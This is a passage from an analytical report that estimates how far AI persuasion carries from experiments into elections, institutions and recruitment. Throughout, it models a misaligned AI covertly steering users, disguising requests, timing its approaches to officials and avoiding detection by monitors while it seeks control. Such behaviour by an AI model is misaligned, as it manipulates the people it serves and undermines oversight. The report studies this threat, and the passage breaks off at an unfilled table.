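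These results also help explain the trade-off in Kalla's experiment. If informing people of a persuader's purpose halves its effect, hiding the purpose roughly doubles it. But a persuader that has to hide its purpose can't spend ten minutes arguing its case, and in Kalla's experiment this restriction reduced the effect by far more than secrecy could have increased it. An AI that wants to influence someone unnoticed faces the same problem, unless its requests look like a normal part of the conversation.

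### The 2026 American midterm elections

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a chance to see what AI persuasion does when nobody pays the audience. Some campaigns used AI agents to text with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the agents work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds.

CBS News reports a firm's own count of more than 3 million messages and more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per hundred messages. That is close to the response rate for the Meta ads, but a conversation can contain many messages, so the share of voters who replied was presumably higher. If each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points from the tuition experiment, the effort would have won about 1,750 supporters. The true number may well be lower, since some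 of the agents were there to listen. CBS News also describes the technique as experimental, so its small scale may partly reflect how new it is.

Advertisers used AI on a much larger scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated ads backed by more than $187 million in spending, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Republicans sponsored most of them. One showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible, and another showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards celebrating the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both men won, as did their party, by a wide margin.

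The election result is weak evidence about the ads and weaker still about AI persuasion. Many polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and an ad that took one percentage point from a winning candidate would leave no visible trace in the result. No comparison group of voters was kept from seeing the ads. AI only produced the pictures, while people decided what the ads said and paid to show them. The ads therefore tested whether cheap, realistic images win votes. They could not answer a person's objections immediately and at length, which is the advantage AI has shown in experiments.

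Foreign governments' covert campaigns had trouble reaching people. AI makes posts cheaper to write, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to read them. CNA cites an analysis by the firm Graphika, which found that posts from three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within the groups' own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 150,000 posts and over 1,000 automated accounts to amplify them. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach an audience, though they can do better if influencers or politicians share their material.

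In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats deception as manipulation. A misaligned AI could also deceive people, and might then not have to change any view they already hold.

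Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the lack of visible effects. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use systems that outperform expert persuaders in experiments, so if this ability carried over to the real world, we should see the results. He finds no evidence of such results and concludes that the ability does not carry over. He treats this gap between experiments and the real world as a test of AI progress in general, because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-grade skills for which researchers can compare test results with real events.

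The strength of this argument depends on how likely we would be to notice successful AI persuasion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI persuasion works in the field. If success would be visible 80 per cent of the time, seeing nothing should lower that probability to about 17 per cent. If success would be visible only 10 per cent of the time, the probability should fall only to about 47 per cent. A swing of several points across a whole country would probably show up in polls and attract researchers, so Tadepalli's argument is fairly strong for mass opinion. It is much weaker for an AI that persuades a few dozen employees, because polls would not pick that up.

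### Influence that outsiders would not see

Daily Maverick's opinion piece *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) makes a similar point about covert influence on ordinary users. It argues that watchdogs can't track what chatbots tell people because each conversation is private. Journalists and opponents can watch a misleading television ad and object to it, but when a chatbot gives a million users slightly different advice, outsiders have nothing comparable to examine.

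The piece goes too far in claiming that nobody monitors these conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up units to watch for harmful content in the election, according to CNA, and OpenAI published a report on an Iran-linked campaign that had put out about 100 articles under invented names. But these efforts are aimed at people who misuse AI, and they might miss a system that was itself steering its users, particularly if each reply looked reasonable on its own. The people it influenced might not come forward either. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that the targets of influence operations have an incentive to keep quiet. Someone who had broken their employer's rules for an AI would have a stronger incentive.

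There is also a reply to the argument about attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 121 million people a day used the leading chatbots in March 2025, and they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further, arguing that future AI systems could influence a person directly and through their allies and social media feeds, and that the person may be unable to avoid AI even if they try. Getting the message to people would then no longer be a bottleneck, and the cost of a Meta ad would be irrelevant.

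Kalla's experiment partly resolves this question. The participants were already using the chatbot, yet its covert persuasion barely moved them, so having someone's attention for eight weeks doesn't guarantee influence over their politics. The rest remains open because each participant had only one chatbot with a hidden agenda, and friends, newspapers and other AI systems could still contradict it. That correction would be missing if a single misaligned system, or several that cooperate, supplied most of what a person reads.

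An analyst therefore can't use one field discount for every scenario. The large British experiments found an average effect of 9.4 scale points. Scaling that effect by the response to the Meta ads leaves less than 0.1 points per person invited, while scaling it by Kalla's ratio leaves about 0.9 points per user of a covertly persuasive assistant. Both calculations concern political opinions, which people can keep without ever discussing them with an AI.

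An employee who asks an assistant to fix a server has to deal with its answer to get the work done. Modellers who think this case is typical of a takeover will apply almost no discount for inattention, while those who expect an AI to win people over to its cause will keep less than a tenth of the laboratory effect. Neither group can cite an experiment on such requests, so their disagreement depends on which situation they think a misaligned AI would exploit.

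## Adding up small effects over a population

An effect too small to notice in any one person can decide a vote if it reaches enough people. The basic sum is

people changed = population × share reached × effect under ordinary conditions × share persisting − people moved the other way

| Factor | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone whose view or action counts towards the outcome | People |
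| Share reached | The fraction of them who actually meet the message; multiplied by the population, it gives the reach | Fraction from 0 to 1 |
| Effect under ordinary conditions | The rise in the share of those people who hold the view or take the action | Percentage points, written as a fraction (1 point = 0.01) |
| Share persisting | How much of that rise remains on the day of the decision | Fraction from 0 to 1 |
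| People moved the other way | Those whom rival persuaders or a backlash turn against the message | People |

The effect has to be in percentage points, because scale points don't count people.

An analyst can easily discount twice for inattention. If an experiment averages over everyone who had access to a chatbot, including those who never raised the topic, the result already accounts for the share of people reached, so the analyst should enter that share as 1. Similarly, the experimental effect is already net of participants whom the chat itself moved the other way, so the last term should subtract only people whom something else moved that way.

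### A chatbot with a billion weekly users

Suppose a chatbot with a billion weekly users favours one side of a policy question. Kalla's eight-week experiment found an effect of 21 percentage points after one openly persuasive conversation under forced exposure, and 1 point on the same topic after eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary use. The persistence rate used here comes from the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, where 5 of the original 13 points, or 38 per cent, remained after five weeks. Nobody has measured whether covert persuasion fades at the same rate.

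| | Forced-exposure effect | Field effect |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share reached | 1 | 1 |
| Effect | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Share persisting | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| People changed, before subtracting any moved the other way | 80 million | 3.8 million |

The field figure is uncertain because Kalla's covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. It also assumes a decision five weeks away. If only a seventh of the effect remained, as in the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total would be about 1.5 million.

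These users live in many countries, so they don't all vote in the same election. Suppose 100 million people vote in one country and half of them use the chatbot. The same calculation then gives 4 million changed voters with the forced-exposure effect and 190,000 with the field effect. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by 8 percentage points in the first case and 0.4 points in the second.

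In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, or about 0.01 percentage points. Karol Nawrocki won the Polish presidency by 1.8 points in 2025, and Ronald Reagan won re-election by 18 points in 1984. A shift of 0.4 points would have reversed the Florida result but not the Polish one. A shift of 8 points would have reversed both, but Reagan would still have won comfortably.

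Treating a change in policy support as a change of vote is a generous assumption. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, chats raised a candidate's stated vote share by about 2 points at most. If the effect in the field were again one twenty-first as large, the margin in the imaginary country would change by 0.04 points, which is still more than Bush's margin in Florida.

How much such a shift matters depends on how close the race would otherwise have been. Suppose forecasters expect a tie, and the errors in their forecasts of the margin are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. A shift of 0.4 points in the margin raises the favoured candidate's chance of winning from 50 to about 54 per cent, and a shift of 8 points raises it to about 98 per cent. If forecasters instead expect the candidate to lose by 18 points, even the 8-point shift leaves the chance of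 winning below 1 per cent.

Because the factors multiply, the one that varies most has the greatest influence on the total. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this factor is exposure. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. For AI, exposure depends on whether a chatbot has to advertise for conversations or people already use it as an assistant. In the Meta trial, fewer than one in a hundred people accepted an advertised conversation. This difference in exposure could change the total a hundredfold, far more than switching from one good model to another would.

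The same multiplication makes it hard to infer how strong the persuasion was from an observed change in a population. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, estimates a persuasion rate of 0.94 per cent for donations if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached. If it reached only a tenth of them, the rate would be 9.45 per cent. The total effect on donations is the same in both cases, so it can't alone distinguish a weak message that everyone heard from a strong one that few people heard.

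### Repeated exposure

Multiplying the effect of one exposure to a chatbot's message by 52 would be a mistake, even for people who use the chatbot every week and could see the message 52 times a year. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) review experiments on partisan news and find only limited evidence that effects accumulate. In one experiment, a second dose of like-minded editorials polarised readers further, but by less than the first. In another, repeated exposure had no more effect than a single exposure.

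Baum and colleagues gave articles for or against legalising marijuana to an initial sample of 7,393 Americans and surveyed them again over the following weeks. Together with two further experiments on breaking up technology companies, the results suggest that a short article or video clip can affect opinions for up to a week. Whether these effects accumulate remains an open question, and the researchers calculated that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of respondents.

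In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang report larger shifts after several exposures to similarly biased content. Their 1,488 participants were undecided American voters who used simulated versions of Google search, X and Alexa. Undecided voters can shift more than most voters, and outside a simulation they would also see content that leans the other way. The finding is compatible with diminishing returns, because the total shift can keep growing while each exposure adds less.

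Decay limits the total even if every exposure is equally strong. Suppose a week's use adds 0.1 percentage points and 90 per cent of whatever has built up survives to the next week. The effect then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = weekly gain / (1 − share retained each week) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 percentage point

Multiplying a weekly effect of 0.1 points by 52 would give 5.2 points after a year. If 98 per cent of the accumulated effect lasted from each week to the next, the total would be about 3.3 points after a year and could never exceed 5. An estimate for a daily assistant therefore depends heavily on the retention rate, which nobody has measured for repeated AI conversations.

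Each round of messages also leaves fewer people to persuade. If 60 per cent of a population already agrees, a persuader can win over at most the other 40 per cent. Suppose each round convinces a tenth of those who remain unconvinced. Ten rounds then win over 26 per cent of the population, whereas multiplying the first round's gain by ten would give 40 per cent. Even 26 per cent is probably too high, because those who resist the early rounds are likely to be the hardest to convince.

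Repeating a message makes some people less likely to support it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Participants with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support measures against climate change, while those with a favourable view became more likely to support them. A chatbot that pressed the same point every week might put off sceptics while winning over sympathisers, and a test of a single conversation would not reveal this.

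### Rival persuaders

Experiments usually expose each participant to one side, but elections have at least two. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effect of hearing both in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). Opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them at the same time. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message as they read it tended to stay with their initial judgment.

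The effects of equally strong persuaders cancel out only if their timing is similar. Suppose half of any effect fades each month. If one campaign's AI wins 5 points six months before an election and its rival's AI wins 5 points one month before, the early campaign has less than 0.1 points left by election day and the late one has 2.5. A persuader that talks to people every day has an advantage because it can always supply the latest message.

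Cancellation also requires both sides to reach the same people. If one AI talks only to young voters and its rival only to pensioners, each persuades its audience unopposed. The effects might offset each other in the national vote, but both groups' opinions would still change. In an election by district, those changes could also affect who wins individual seats.

In the contest between AI and human experts, AI moved opinions by about 13 scale points and professional canvassers moved them by about 7. No conversation in that contest had persuaders on opposite sides, so it is only a guess that an AI arguing against canvassers would win by 6 points, or that two equally good AIs would tie. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to AI doesn't guarantee a fair contest. The companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for, and so favour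 one side while selling to both.

Even without a direct opponent, an AI may replace another source of influence. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that estimates of social impact should compare AI use with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. If a campaign replaces a canvasser's conversation with an AI chat, the gain is the difference of about 6 points between them, not the AI's full 13. If the chat replaces an hour of watching football, the full effect counts. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to measure this displacement before they can convert effects per conversation into effects on society.

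### Many conversations with the same model

Rival influences often cancel by chance. If a million advisers each win one vote for one of two parties, and a coin toss decides which, the typical difference between the parties is about 1,000 votes, because random differences grow only with the square root of the number of advisers. If the advisers instead share a slight lean, so that each has a 51 per cent chance of favouring the same party, the expected difference is 20,000 votes, and it grows in proportion to the number of advisers. With 100 million advisers, coin tosses would typically produce a difference of about 10,000 votes, and the shared lean would produce one of about 2 million.

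Copies of one model share the same training and often the same instructions, whereas human canvassers differ in their opinions and in how they argue. A bias that looks trivial in one conversation can therefore push a whole population in one direction when a million copies share it. Using several competing models helps only if their biases differ.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that these biases are often similar across models. They asked nine models from five families to turn human-written arguments into social media posts or to improve existing posts, on 13 contested topics in all. They told the models to preserve the author's meaning, then used automatic classifiers to score how strongly each text favoured or opposed the issue. The models still shifted the posts, mostly in the same directions, for instance towards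 gun control and feminism and against atheism. A user who switches from one company's model to another's might therefore have their posts shifted in much the same way.

A model's stated opinion on a topic doesn't reliably predict which way its edits will bias posts about that topic. The correlation between the two was only moderate, at 0.41. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits made people's posts less favourable to it.

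A platform can also create a shared bias with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts, and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's comments supported the post 35 per cent of the time when it was pro-choice and more than half the time when it was pro-life. The gap estimated with a statistical model was 24 percentage points (95 per cent credible interval 9 to 38). The researchers then removed X's instructions one at a time. The bias was no longer statistically significant when they removed the instruction asking for insights "challenging mainstream narratives".

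This is good evidence that one sentence in a prompt can tilt what many readers see toward one side. The study didn't measure readers' opinions, so it doesn't show how they respond. The sample was also small and covered one topic, and another AI model judged which side each comment supported.

### When people pass the influence on

People who have talked to an AI go on to talk to each other, which could spread its influence or dilute it. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a simulation. They presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports that models changed the direction of posts and that such shifts could accumulate across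 networks. The researchers measured the changes, but the accumulation comes entirely from the simulation.

The simulation extends a standard model of how opinions spread. In every round, each person's new opinion is a weighted average:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

Here λ (lambda) is stubbornness, the weight people give to their own starting opinion. The AI rewrites posts before others read them. In the simplest version,

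opinion in the rewritten post = m × author's opinion + (1 − m) × AI's neutral point

where m is the share of the author's opinion that survives the rewriting, and the neutral point is the opinion that the AI would leave unchanged. Suppose average opinion is 40 on a 0–100 scale, the AI's neutral point is 80 and m is 0.9. Rewriting everyone's posts once shifts them by 4 points on average.

Readers then move towards the rewritten posts and write new ones, which the AI shifts again. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final change in average opinion is the one-off shift multiplied by

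(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final change from a one-off shift of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 7.6 points |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 18.9 points |

Conversation between people therefore weakens the AI's influence if they are stubborn enough and otherwise amplifies it. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using a rewriting pattern taken from one model's edits. They assumed that 60 per cent of users had the AI edit all their posts. In the most extreme case, the change in average opinion was 8.9 times the one-off shift. A large multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a large change, since a one-off shift of half a point would still grow to less than five points.

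The simulation used a real network and real edits, but the users' opinions, stubbornness and responses were simulated. The researchers tried a range of values for stubbornness, and the table shows how much the results depend on that choice. The simulation does not separately reduce the effect for people who scroll past a post, and it includes no newspapers or personal experience that contradict the AI. It also keeps the network fixed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that AI can change who interacts with whom, which might expose people to more opposing views or to fewer. The simulation makes amplification plausible, but its multiplier is not suitable for use in a forecast.

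### From votes to control

With reasonable inputs, the sum can estimate a change in votes, or, in a version that uses scale points, a change in average opinion. Either may matter for takeover risk if, for example, it helps elect a government that loosens the oversight of AI. Suppose such a government would raise the probability of takeover from 2 to 3 per cent, and the field effect raises its party's chance of winning by 4 percentage points, as in the tied race above. Persuading voters then adds 0.04 percentage points to the probability of takeover. All these inputs are invented, but they show how a change in a party's chance of winning can lead to a much smaller change in the probability of takeover.

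Even a decisive change in public opinion doesn't give an AI control of an institution. If 60 per cent of voters came to favour letting an AI run the electricity grid, parliament would still have to pass a law, officials would have to write the rules and grant access, and courts could block any of it. The average effect on the public is a poor guide to what these few legislators, officials and judges would do.

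Elections also recur, so as long as courts and officials enforce the results, a new majority can repeal what the old one approved, which it could not do after a takeover. An AI that relied on public opinion alone would have to keep its majority from election to election, or use one victory to gain powers that later voters could not take back. Gaining those powers would again require officials to hand them over and courts to allow it.

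## What advertising and campaign research shows about very small effects

After an analyst discounts laboratory results to reflect ordinary conditions, the remaining effect on opinion may be a percentage point or less. Advertisers and political campaigns have long dealt with effects this small. They pay for millions of exposures, most of which achieve nothing, and need to know whether the few that work cover the cost. Their experiments also record purchases and votes among people who are free to ignore the message.

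### When a tiny effect pays for itself

An ad pays for itself if the profit from the extra sales at least equals the cost of showing it. The lowest response that achieves this is

break-even rate = cost per exposure / profit per additional sale

*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives an example in which showing an ad to one person costs half a cent and each additional sale earns $30. The ad breaks even if it produces one additional sale for every 6,000 people who see it (0.005 / 30).

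Suppose an advertiser pays $30,000 to reach 6 million people at that price. If one person in 5,000 buys because of the ad, the 1,200 additional sales bring in $36,000, and the advertiser gains $6,000. If one in 8,000 does, the 750 additional sales bring in $22,500, and the advertiser loses $7,500. The shares of people who buy because of the ad differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Real campaigns have effects about this small. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 randomised experiments with ads on Facebook and related platforms. Facebook withheld a company's ads from a random control group and showed those users the runner-up in each ad auction instead. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered more than 7 million users in the United States. For the last step in the buying process, usually a purchase, the median effect was 0.02 percentage points,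 or one additional action for every 5,000 people who saw the ads.

Advertising with such small effects can also cost more than it earns. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television ads on the sales of 288 consumer brands, most of them well established. They had no randomised control group, so they relied on differences in advertising that probably had little to do with demand, such as those that arose when cheap slots happened to be available in one local market but not another. For the median brand, 1 per cent more advertising raised sales by 0.014 per cent.

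The median brand spent $10.5 million a year on television ads and had sales of $341 million. On those figures, another $105,000 of advertising would add about $48,000 in sales. At a profit margin of 30 per cent, that is about $14,000 in profit, far less than the ads cost. Shapiro and colleagues did their own calculation for each brand and estimated that more than 80 per cent lost money on the ads they ran in an average week.

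A misaligned AI that steers the users of an existing assistant doesn't have to buy their attention, so its financial break-even rate is close to zero. The main downside for it is the risk that someone notices. Whether a tiny effect is worth that risk depends on how much the risk grows with each conversation, and we can't learn that from advertising research.

### How many people it takes to detect a tiny effect

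Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50 per cent, they had to add 35 cents per person to sales to earn a return of 25 per cent. The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the experimenters were looking for a 35-cent difference in an outcome with a standard deviation of $75.

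The probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists is its statistical power. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to be detected. This sample size gives an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is σ√(2/n). For 80 per cent power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

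For the typical retailer, the rule gives 16 × 75² / 0.35², or about 735,000 people per group, to show that the ads had any effect at all. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents of additional sales per person, so showing that it made money means distinguishing 35 cents from 28. That difference is a fifth of the 35-cent effect, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, about 18 million per group. Only three of Lewis and Rao's 25 experiments were precise enough to distinguish reliably between a 50 per cent return and breaking even.

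For a yes/no outcome, the variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who answer yes. It is 0.25 when the group is evenly split, and the rule then gives these numbers:

| Change to be detected | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 1 percentage point | 40,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 4 million |
| 0.05 percentage points | 16 million |

An experiment with 5,000 people per group that finds no difference has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about two percentage points on either side of zero. This result rules out a shift of five points, but it can't rule out a shift of 0.05 points, which would be 50,000 people among 100 million voters. It also doesn't make a shift of 0.05 points more likely than it was before.

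Kalla's covert chatbot had an estimated effect of 0.034 SD over eight weeks, which is small enough for these limits to matter. Reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 14,000 people per group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for participants' earlier opinions. Kalla's experiment had 3,160 people in three groups, so it is weak evidence on whether the true effect was zero or, say, twice the estimate.

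Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 100,000 people per group, the standard error in the retail example is about 34 cents, almost as large as the true effect of 35 cents. An estimate has to reach about 55 cents to be statistically significant, even in a lenient test that looks only for increases. Every significant increase therefore overstates the true effect by more than half. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published average will be too high.

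This may be one reason why Shapiro and colleagues found smaller effects than earlier research had. Reviews of published studies had reported that 1 per cent more advertising raised sales by over 0.15 per cent on average, compared with 0.023 per cent in Shapiro and colleagues' study. An older series of randomised experiments on 141 brands, which they consider unlikely to suffer from selective publication, had found a rise of 0.05 per cent for established products.

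An auditor checking an AI for covert influence would also need huge samples to measure a very small effect on users' opinions. To detect a shift of 0.05 percentage points, the auditor would need two groups of 16 million people each, using different versions of the assistant and answering the same question. A company with a billion weekly users might manage that, but an outside researcher could not. Examining what the assistant writes is more practical, because a consistent slant can be obvious in a few thousand replies even if its effect on readers is too small to measure.

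### Why large claims shrink

Most firms estimate the effect of their ads without an experiment. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) attributes this partly to cost, since a firm that analyses its ordinary records doesn't have to withhold ads from potential customers. Simply comparing people who saw an ad with people who did not can overstate the ad's effect, because advertisers aim their ads at likely buyers, who would have bought more anyway.

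This bias can be far larger than the effect. In Lewis and Rao's break-even example, the ad causes one sale per 6,000 people. If the people who see it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the simple comparison shows a difference about 600 times the true effect. Lewis and Rao cite a 2008 article in which the president of the measurement firm comScore used such comparisons to report a 300 per cent improvement in outcomes. They reply that if ads worked that well, advertisers should be paying at least ten times as much for them.

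Gordon and colleagues tested whether better data and statistics could remove the bias. Among people assigned to receive ads in the Facebook experiments, they compared those who saw the ads with those who did not. They had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, such as age, interests and past online activity, to adjust for differences between the groups. They used two methods, one that matches similar users and a newer machine-learning method that also predicts what each user would have done. The table shows the median increase in each type of action according to the experiments and the two adjusted comparisons.

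| Action | Randomised experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The adjusted estimates for final steps were about five and thirteen times the experimental estimate. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, attribute the overestimates to missing records of the auctions that decide who sees an ad. They doubt that advertisers could do better with the less detailed data they have.

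Comparisons between users and non-users of an AI assistant have the same weakness. If daily users share the assistant's political views more often than other people do, it may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen an assistant they already agreed with. The bias can also hide influence, because if an assistant argues mainly with people who disagree with it, its users will look unpersuaded even if it has changed some minds.

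The large experiments on AI persuasion don't have this problem, because they assign people at random. They also have ample statistical power. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 scale points, an experiment needs only about 110 people per group to detect a shift of 9.4 points. The main reason to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory is that people can ignore the AI there.

### What campaigns achieve

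Political campaigns give a closer comparison, since they try to change views that people already hold. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and ads, and adds nine new ones. In the combined earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election raised support for a candidate by an estimated 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, which they consider practically zero.

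Whether an effect is practically zero depends on what it costs to produce and how close the contest is. An advertiser who needs one sale per 6,000 people would be very happy with one in 800. At one vote per 800 letters, a campaign paying an assumed 50 cents per letter would spend $400 per vote. But in Florida in 2000, where about 6 million people voted, one in 800 would have been 7,500 people, about 14 times George W. Bush's margin of 537 votes.

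Contact had a larger effect where voters had no party label to guide them, raising support by 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0) in votes on ballot measures. Contact more than two months before a general election raised support by about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately, but this estimate was imprecise, and the studies that measured again later found no lasting effect. Kalla and Broockman argue that as election day approaches, voters return to their party and have already heard the arguments they care about. An employee who receives an unfamiliar request from an AI also has no party label as a guide, so the near-zero result for general elections may underestimate the effect in that case.

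Critics of field experiments object that a single letter or ad is too small a dose. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger one. Before the 2020 American election, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 ad impressions.

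Official records showed that turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the treatment group, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between these effects was barely statistically significant. If Acronym spent the same amount on everyone in the treatment group, it paid about $5.20 per person, or $1,300 for each additional Biden-leaning voter. Even with 2 million people, the trial couldn't rule out an average effect of 0.05 points in either direction.

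Turnout records don't show whom people voted for, so Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, randomised pro-Democratic Facebook and Instagram ads by postal area in Florida in 2018 and compared local election results. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, but the estimated effects on the Democratic vote share were very small.

Getting supporters to vote may be easier than changing people's minds. In a 2010 experiment with 61 million Facebook users, a message encouraging people to vote increased turnout. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found a significant increase again in the 2012 presidential election, when many other organisations were also urging people to vote.

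*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that an average near zero can also hide larger effects in some groups. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, choosing whom to visit based on those results gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition. An AI that could observe the results of millions of conversations might find persuadable people more easily than a campaign can.

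### Where the advertising analogy fails

An advertiser profits from every additional sale, wherever and whenever it happens, but taking control of an institution usually requires several people in the same place to change what they do at the same time.

Suppose an AI needs three votes from a committee of five. All five members initially oppose it, and it has the same independent chance of persuading each one. The table compares the AI's chance of getting the three votes with an advertiser's sales at the same rate of persuasion.

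| Chance of persuading each person | Additional sales per million people | Chance of winning the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 1 in 12.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 117 |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 1 in 2 |

When the chance of persuading each person rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10, sales increase 500-fold, while the chance of winning the committee increases about 100 million-fold. Approaching more committees can't make up for a weak effect. At the typical Facebook rate, an AI that approached a million such committees would have only about a 1 in 12,500 chance of winning even one. The calculation assumes that members decide independently, so it understates the AI's chances if they follow one another's lead or rely on the same advice.

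Timing is a further difficulty. A sale in March still counts toward the year's revenue, but an official whom the AI persuades in March may have changed their mind by December. If three officials each support a proposal for one randomly chosen month of the year, the chance that all three support it in the same month is 1 in 144. An AI that can choose when to approach them would have a much better chance, particularly if it only needs their agreement for a few hours.

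An advertiser also risks little by failing to persuade most people. The 5,999 people who ignore an ad think no worse of the company, and most forget they saw it. If an AI asks 6,000 people to help it evade its developers and one agrees, any of the other 5,999 can report it. An AI can avoid much of this risk by making requests that look harmless, but it then has to get what it needs from people who don't know what they are helping with.

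The advertising evidence may also understate how much an AI could persuade an individual. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to new products, and most of the brands Shapiro and colleagues studied were familiar. A request from an AI may be as unfamiliar as a new product, and an AI, unlike an ad, can answer objections.

The analogy with advertising works best when an AI needs to persuade only one person, who could be anyone in a large group. If 50,000 employees could each approve a certain request and the AI would persuade one in 5,000 to do so, the expected number of approvals is ten. However, the one-in-5,000 rate comes from people buying ordinary products, and the rate may be far lower for an act that could get someone fired.

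## How many recruits mass exposure produces

Recruitment depends on the few people in a population who are unusually willing to join, and their number can change a lot even when average willingness barely changes.

### What a small shift does to the tail

Suppose that people's willingness to take some dangerous step follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that only those at least 4 SD above the average would take it. That is about 3 people in 100,000. If persuasion makes everyone more willing by the same amount, some of those just below the cutoff cross it:

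share above the cutoff = 1 − Φ(c − s)

Here c is the cutoff and s is the shift, both in SD, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. In Kalla's experiment, s was 0.034 SD for eight weeks of covert persuasion and 0.36 SD for one open conversation. The table gives the number of people per 100,000 above each cutoff.

| Cutoff | No persuasion | Everyone shifts by 0.034 SD | Everyone shifts by 0.36 SD |
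|---|---|---|---|
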